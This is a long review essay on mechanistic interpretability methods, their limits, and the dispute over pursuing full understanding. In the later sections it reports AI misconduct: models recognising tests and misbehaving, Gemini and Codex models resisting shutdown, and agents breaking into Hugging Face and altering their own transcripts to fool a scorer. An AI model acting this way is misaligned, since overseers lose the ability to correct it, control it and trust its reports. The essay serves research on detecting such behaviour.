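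An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained adapted copies of four models on about a million examples each. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. This takes relatively little compute, at 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion weights. An NLA for Gemma-3-27B needed a day and a half on 16 GPUs for its reinforcement learning alone. It also writes up to 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical for long transcripts.

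Asking a question is convenient if the researcher knows what to ask, but nobody investigating the Russian replies would have thought to ask about mistranslated training data. The oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation involving memorable brand names.

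An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and infer the answer from that text, which a reader of the text could do without the activation. Other answers are too generic to check, including about half of the free-text answers in tests on safety tasks that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites.

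Donnelly and colleagues built a test with known answers. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop writing about evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens readout and activation oracles. None of these methods predicted it reliably, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The researchers did not test NLAs, so the Opus 4.6 percentages still have not been checked in a comparable way.

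### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an NLA's text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, people in a village might all know which house "the haunted one" refers to, although no house is haunted. NLA training scores only the reconstruction, just as ordinary training scores only a network's outputs, and many different texts can lead to the same reconstruction.

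*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a reader model given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The wrong names share letters with the right one, which may have helped the reconstructor.

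This measure is probably too strict for statements about a model's plans. For instance, the word "rabbit" was not in the first line of the couplet, so the text could not support a statement that the model planned to use it. Invented names and quotations are still errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had hoped training would reduce such errors, because deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the error rate in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, errors increased as reconstruction improved. The Anthropic researchers trust broad themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

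The two copies might also develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seemed to depend little on the exact wording. But a code made of false statements would survive translation. If "the door is red" has come to stand for an angry customer, "la porte est rouge" would convey the same meaning.

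Dingeto found codes of this kind in small networks trained on template stories whose contents he knew exactly. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the false statements lost most of their effect while true ones kept theirs. He also altered 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test misses many real dependencies, so the reconstruction probably depends on a larger share of the claims. Still, a good score for a whole description is weak evidence for any single claim in it.

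Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess is no better than before. If the activation and the guess both have length 1, the expected squared error is 2 with or without the text.

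Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose right, so it earns a reward. In their experiments, this method kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims, but did not eliminate them.

Another remedy is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a model check claims against the source text during a short final phase of training, which improved accuracy substantially. When they used the check throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The check works only for claims about the text, whereas an auditor mainly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

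Some of their other tests come closer to that. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information the model had encoded but could not report when asked. However, performance on some tests declined with longer training even as reconstruction kept improving.

### What the model represents and how it computed it

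Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with the square on a wrong option. If Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge had to determine whether the square was the cause from the NLA's description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances.

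In one of the Opus 4.6 cases, such methods were not enough on their own. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To find out how the model came to report 491 instead of 492, the researchers used an attribution graph, which showed attention drawing on both numbers but more strongly on 491.

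The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that the lens finds variables rather than the algorithm that computes them. For the networks that add modulo a prime, a perfect translation of the final activations would give the correct sum whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Zhong's group could distinguish these algorithms only by studying how the scores depended on the distance between the two inputs.

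## What theory says about unique and complete explanations

The tests that researchers normally apply can tell the Clock from the Pizza, but two other explanations of a network may both pass every one of them. Even a correct explanation may be impossible to find or prove in practice. The theoretical results on these problems concern networks with fixed weights, so they hold however the network was trained, and minibatch noise cannot be the cause of the problems.

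### Several circuits in one network

Consider a network that has to report whether exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, equals 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

and answers yes if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is above one half.

| Input $(a, b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $-2h_4$ | Sum |
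|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If we set $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero, the network still answers correctly on all four inputs, using only the difference between $a$ and $b$. If we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero instead, it also answers correctly on all four, but by counting the ones and subtracting 2 if there are two. Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons are enough on their own to produce the correct answer on every input.

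Even a single circuit can have two descriptions. In the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$, one neuron detects "$a$ and not $b$" and the other detects "$b$ and not $a$". The output can be described as either the OR or the XOR of the two neurons, because these gates differ only when both neurons are active, and no input activates both.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. According to the summary of that work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), different circuits, interpretations and matches between network and algorithm could all meet the field's criteria at once.

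Chen, Jin and colleagues have since found something similar in language models (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). They used a standard task in which the model reads a sentence that mentions Kristi and Juana and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should prefer "Juana" to "Kristi" as the next word. They treated GPT-2 as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and searched for a small set that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet both choose the right name every time.

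However, GPT-2 was right only 46% of the time without the first set's 1,158 connections, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the other working set remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the other set works only after the search has removed connections that interfere with it. If the second explanation is right, choosing what to remove is a little like training, and the circuit is partly a product of the search.

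Makou and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, that the different circuits they found were descriptions of the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens, using tokens from three frequency bands (rare, common and in between). The circuits differed between bands, and even between repeated runs on the same band. But connections found only for one band also helped with the others, and in models with more than 70 million weights, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect real differences, as they did in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

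The two studies are compatible, because Chen's search rewarded low overlap and Makou's didn't. Together they suggest that two different circuit diagrams may describe the same mechanism, and that any one diagram may not be the only possible one.

The same question arises for groups of neurons. In Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how many neurons such a change requires in smaller models. For each two-step question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step. For the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. Across all the questions, replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer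 in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced the same change on their own.

This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, circuits for confident answers are closer to unique than circuits for less confident ones.

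A circuit's properties also depend on the units it is made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but not consistent.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Another approach starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. For the task with Juana and Kristi, an algorithm might record the order in which the names appear and then use that order to choose a name. To test this, researchers run the network on one sentence, replace the part of the hidden layer that supposedly stores the order with the same part from a run on another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is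 high, they say the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The variable may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first translate the hidden vector $h$ into new coordinates with a reversible map $\phi$. They swap some of the new coordinates and translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h_{\text{other}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h)\big).$$

Here $S$ marks the coordinates that should hold the variable. In the flat-price network whose neurons carry $a+d$ and $a-d$, a linear map would recover floor area and distance separately. Most studies allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

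Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer gives each input its own hidden vector.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that produces it.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
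- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, at least for interventions that use values from other inputs. This is roughly because $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden vector, so the map can assign to that vector whatever values the algorithm would compute. After a swap, it can return a hidden vector that leads to the required answer. Since the map can carry out the algorithm itself, we can't infer anything from a perfect score about how the network computes.

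The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task in Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-weight model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but their most flexible map had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy throughout training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

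The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low, though the maps did generalise to new sentences built from familiar names. Testing on new inputs therefore removes some false matches.

Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but it requires assuming that the network stores its variables linearly. There is evidence that networks store some variables nonlinearly, which a linear search could miss. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more believable but could not justify this formally. Researchers had the same argument years earlier about how complex a probe should be, and never agreed.

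The result does not undermine every intervention. When Lindsey's group replaced Texas with California, they used fixed directions from a separate prompt, which left far less freedom than training a map to produce the desired answers.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

One way to choose among many circuits is to prefer the smallest. ACDC, the automatic method that Makou's group used, tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal does damage. If we do the same with the neurons of the XOR network in the order $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, we are left with $h_3$ and $h_4$. In the reverse order, we have to keep $h_4$ at first, because without it the network gives the wrong answer for $(1, 1)$. We can then remove $h_3$, but not $h_2$ or $h_1$. One pass therefore ends with three neurons, although removing $h_3$ has made $h_4$ unnecessary.

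A second pass would fix this, but repeated passes are not enough in general. Two parts that cancel each other can both look necessary, even though removing them together changes nothing. Similarly, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* (Niels and Iván) found that, under a widely used set of definitions, a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal and still contain a smaller circuit that is also all three.

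Checking every subset would avoid these mistakes, but the number of subsets doubles with each added part. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, 40 have about a trillion, and for GPT-2's 32,500 connections the number has nearly 10,000 digits. Yavuz could test every subset only because a gradient estimate had first narrowed the candidates to 12 neurons, so his results do not rule out alternatives involving the other neurons.

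Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this growth. They proved that many basic problems, including finding a smallest circuit, are intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result as its reason for not requiring circuits to be minimal.

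This result rules out a fast, general procedure that always finds the smallest circuit. It concerns the worst case, so some networks, possibly most trained ones, could still be easy. Small circuits may still exist, and a useful one may be easy to find. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is intractable in general, but software routinely finds excellent routes.

Trained networks are not necessarily easy cases either, since ordinary training does not reward a network for having a circuit that is easy to find. The sparse training that Gao's group used leaves far fewer connections to search, but it does not guarantee that the search finds the smallest circuit.

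### Proving that a network works

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to test explanations. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

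All the models used the same mechanism. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to. If the input contains one 50 and three 40s, almost all the attention goes to the 50. With three 49s instead of the 40s, the 50 gets $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53%.

The longest proof runs the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head averages what it attends to. If the model is right when each smaller number appears without the others, it is also right when they appear together, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs also use the attention pattern. Numbers far below the maximum get so little attention that one worst-case assumption can cover all of them, instead of a separate check for each.

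| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

Every row is a valid proof about the same models, so the true accuracy is the same throughout. The guarantees fall because each shortcut leaves something out, and the guarantee must hold even if the omitted part does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were stronger for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. The guarantee is therefore a useful measure of an explanation, since a plausible explanation that leaves out something important will give a weak guarantee.

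The last two rows differ only in how the proof limits the leftover error, and limiting that error is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is simple, with one component about 620 times larger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless.

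More layers would make this worse. Suppose each layer barely changes the size of an error in practice but could triple it in the worst case. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error about 59,000 times larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why these errors don't build up. If so, part of the difficulty comes from the networks themselves, and better tools would not remove it. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with weaker arguments about what typically happens.

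Other researchers seek guarantees about the circuit instead of the model. Swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee stability under such changes. Stability alone is a limited result, because the circuits of whole heads and blocks were consistent without being specific to a task.

### Limiting what the ignored details can do

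Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because the molecules' individual movements hardly affect it. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for a similar separation of scales in neural networks. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to average repeatedly over fine details and work out which quantities still matter.

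Let $c$ be a coarse description of the network, $\delta$ a change in the details that it leaves out, and $X$ some behaviour we care about. The guarantee they want has roughly the form

$$|X(c, \delta) - X(c, 0)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every allowed } \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the details don't need explaining, because no combination of them could change the behaviour much. This would fill the gap in Gross's proofs, which had to assume that the unexplained parts could change the behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable.

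This is a research plan, and nobody has yet proved such a limit for a realistic language model. In physics, the separation often depends on locality, meaning that things mainly affect their neighbours. Networks have no agreed definition of neighbours. The right measure of scale might be the length of a stretch of text, the variance of a direction or something still unknown. Greenspan and colleagues expect to establish the property first in toy models.

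They also suggest testing it empirically, by disturbing only the supposedly irrelevant details and watching the behaviour. Bushnaq's group ran this kind of test when it searched for damaging masks, and found that disturbing the details ignored by that decomposition did harm the behaviour. A different way of dividing the network might do better.

### What makes an explanation valid

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond to the problem of multiple explanations by requiring an explanation to do more than match the model's outputs. For a given range of inputs, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also predicts the model's activations at every layer. They want explanations to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it,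 trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be falsifiable.

Explanatory faithfulness removes much of the ambiguity in the XOR network. An account that mentions only $h_1$ and $h_2$ predicts every output correctly but omits the other two neurons, so it fails. The faithful account is that the network computes XOR in two ways and adds the results. The circuits seemed to be competing explanations only because we had looked for the smallest part of the network that could compute XOR.

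The definition is harder to apply to larger networks. A complete list of the weights predicts every activation perfectly, so an explanation must be brief as well as faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, since they regard understanding as a kind of compression. But a short algorithm has variables like "the order of the names", while a layer has thousands of numbers. Comparing them requires a map from one to the other, and the problem Sutter identified arises again if any map is allowed.

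Even a linear map allows more than one faithful explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* points out that changing the coordinates of an internal variable, and adjusting the next step to match, gives another equally faithful account. For example, we can describe the same network for predicting flat prices as using either area and distance or their sum and difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation also depends on what its users already understand, how much precision they need and how they measure it. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

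This allows for several true explanations of one network. Descriptions at different levels of detail can both be right, as when a small dictionary has one entry for scientists and a larger one has separate entries for Einstein and Turing. We can test whether two explanations conflict by checking whether they predict different results for some intervention. OR and XOR do, since forcing $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be active together makes the XOR network output yes, as OR predicts and XOR does not. But no input can produce that state, so both descriptions predict the network's behavior equally well without intervention.

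## The dispute over aiming for full understanding

A network may have several true explanations, and researchers disagree about whether to aim for even one complete explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against trying. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts answered several doubts about the field, including the claim that nobody can interpret neural networks in any meaningful sense. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defended that aim a few days later, speaking only for himself. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities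 update* that Anthropic's team had changed course too.

These arguments often mix up whether a complete explanation exists, whether anyone could find or check it, and whether researchers need it. A complete explanation might exist even if no one can find or check it, and researchers might be able to find one without needing it.

| | Does one exist? | Could anyone find and check it? | Is it needed? |
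|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Probably not in a form people could grasp | Probably not | No |
| Potts | Probably | Probably, perhaps with new methods | Deeper understanding is, once behavioural tests start to fail |
| Gao | Perhaps not | Worth a long attempt, starting with small models | Yes, as far as it is achievable |
| Google DeepMind | Some clear structure, plus a long tail of messy rules | Far out of reach, but not ruled out | No |
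| Lindsey | Anthropic's earlier agenda aimed at one | Open; the safety reasons for the change don't depend on it | Not for the most urgent safety work |

### Terabytes into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person could keep in mind would have to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If such compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

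Memorised facts are a good argument against expecting one paragraph to stand in for a whole model. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people. Each birthday takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, so the list takes about a megabyte, and no explanation can shorten it much because birthdays follow no rule. But an explanation of how the model looks up a birthday could be short, and someone auditing the model would usually care more about the lookup than about the list.

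The objection is harder to dismiss for rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those situations. Evidence from small models is mixed. Gross's group found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, yet Gao's short account of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had been looking for. A short explanation can expose rare failures caused by the mechanism it describes, but it will miss those caused by whatever it leaves out.

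Researchers at Google DeepMind think that networks contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also help performance. They credit the field's successes to the legible part. One sign of such a tail is that larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, so the error isn't just interference. If this picture is right, a complete explanation would have to include the whole tail. The team is content to ignore the tail or to put an upper bound on how much it could matter. Ignoring it is risky for the reason Hendrycks and Hiscott give, and Greenspan's research plan aims to prove such a bound but has not yet done so.

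Potts is more hopeful, arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem discouraged. The comparison is fair about access, because researchers can record every activation, repeat a computation and change any weight. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and training set the weights. An AI agent is also not a closed system once it calls tools and acts on the results. And biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of any animal, so the comparison supports studying networks more than aiming for a complete understanding of them.

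### A decade of results

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, but researchers found in 2020 that setting some of the classifier's layers to random values barely changed the maps. In 2021, others found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the same neuron responded to different kinds of sentences in another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months applying interpretability methods to a single task in its 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from such work "roughly nonexistent".

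Potts rejects that kind of verdict for AI research in general. The discovery of induction heads, for example, helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he conceded in 2025 that he could not point to a success story in safety. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had become extremely flattering, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without finding a circuit.

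A clearer success came soon afterwards with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests but had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team measured the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which made the model less aware of being tested. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction itself might have caused the misbehaviour, if the difference also represented related concepts, but doubts that it did.

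Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here. The result is evidence against both sides' stronger claims, because interpretability produced something valuable from a very partial understanding of the model.

Complete reverse-engineering has made less progress. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one. If a part contributes 3 to an output and a backup supplies 2 once that part is gone, the experiment shows an effect of only 1. Google DeepMind's researchers also cite long interactions with tools and the persistent errors of learned dictionaries as obstacles. In September 2025, after interviewing Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reported that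 Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Gao sees a more encouraging trend. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 chooses between names such as Juana and Kristi. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the MLP blocks. Gao's group can use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours of similar complexity in a weight-sparse model. The group also uses a slightly stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than over the task.

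The comparison is biased toward the newer circuits because Gao's group trained its model to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this, and that neurons picked at random from such a model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao sees this as room for progress and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

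Size may not be the only obstacle to full understanding. *AlgZoo*, announced in January 2026, presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights. That many numbers would fit on a few pages, so if these models prove hard to explain, their size cannot be the reason.

### Telling confusion from scheming

Gao wants deeper understanding mainly because different causes can produce the same behaviour. A model that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it, or it may be scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goal. Gao compares behavioural testing to printing a few of a program's values and guessing what went wrong. With a debugger, a programmer can watch the program run and may discover several false assumptions at once. He also expects methods that people understand to keep working for longer as models change, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

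Simpler methods have sometimes been enough. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, and the Google team could not investigate those models because they are closed.

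One critic asked Gao what full understanding would mean in practice, since nobody could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Perhaps a person would only have to answer one question at a time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to rule out any hidden mechanism elsewhere that changes it, which again requires an account of the whole model. The six pieces that seemed to explain the princess sentence fell short for this reason. If Gao settles for strongly supported answers instead of certain ones, his aim differs from the pragmatic one mainly in degree. He accepts that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding.

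### Measuring progress by tasks

The pragmatic programme starts from a problem instead of a method. Researchers choose a long-term goal (Google DeepMind calls it a North Star), such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then a proxy task that they can measure on current models. They try prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether a discovery helps with some objective task.

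This approach grew out of the team's frustration with sparse autoencoders. As Nanda describes it, the team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning much about what they were good for. Work on practical tasks then showed that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler tools are better at detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind.

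A proxy task can test understanding, as when researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Proxy tasks can also mislead, and Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that such tasks crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, and if researchers judge both by the same scores, the work that scores well will survive even if other work explains more. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders provide neither understanding nor usefulness, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a statement, and the statement may be false. The complaint about understanding is fair, given how many unsupported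 claims Lek's group found. But the essay overstates the complaint about usefulness, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions made auditors several times more likely to discover a hidden motive.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its team members disagree about how much of it to do. People who favour practical work also differ in how they use tasks. Lindsey told the team that he finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

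### Handing the work to AI agents

If the main obstacle is the amount of work, AI agents could change what is feasible. Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and test their explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Agents can already do some of this. In Tigges's study, they wrote descriptions of neurons that held up fairly well in tests, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only modestly better than chance at picking out which of several similar dictionary entries mattered.

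Running more experiments also produces more false findings by chance. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions seemed to respond. Similarly, if an agent tests 10,000 false hypotheses about a network, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, about 500 will pass. Statistical corrections can deal with this only if the agent reports how many hypotheses it tried, including the ones that failed.

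A correct explanation may still be too long for anyone to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token. If each neuron had a 20-word label, the explanation of one token would be 5.7 million words long and take more than nine working weeks to read at 250 words a minute.

People could check a random sample instead. If they examine 300 labels and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Among 286,000 labels, that still allows more than 2,800 errors. Scattered mistakes might do little harm, but a dishonest agent could place its errors where they would hide something.

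The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates this worry. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones. An agent that earns a score for its explanations would have a similar incentive.

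A weaker but more trusted model might do the checking. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones and that the Platonic representation hypothesis is right. But the measured alignment between real models is weak, and the Clock and the Pizza show that models with similar representations can use different algorithms. Google DeepMind suggests studying the problem now by letting only a weaker model see a strong model's outputs, to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than they are.

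*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford, would keep human experts in charge. Its tools would explain a model in terms that experts in a field already use, and predict the side effects of an intervention before anyone makes it. The agenda proposes experiments but does not yet report results.

Researchers have less need to trust an explanation's author when they can score the explanation without reading it. A program can check a proof about a network no matter who wrote the proof, although the known proofs give weak guarantees for deeper networks. Testing predictions is easier to scale. testingthewaters proposes testing whether explanations predict a model's behaviour on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns it has to learn from the prompt better than reading the prompt does. Agents could run thousands of these tests, but the inputs would have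 to come from someone other than the agent that wrote the explanation. A good score would still be weak evidence about kinds of input that nobody tried.

### What safety teams need now

Anthropic's team used to work mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how those components work together. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

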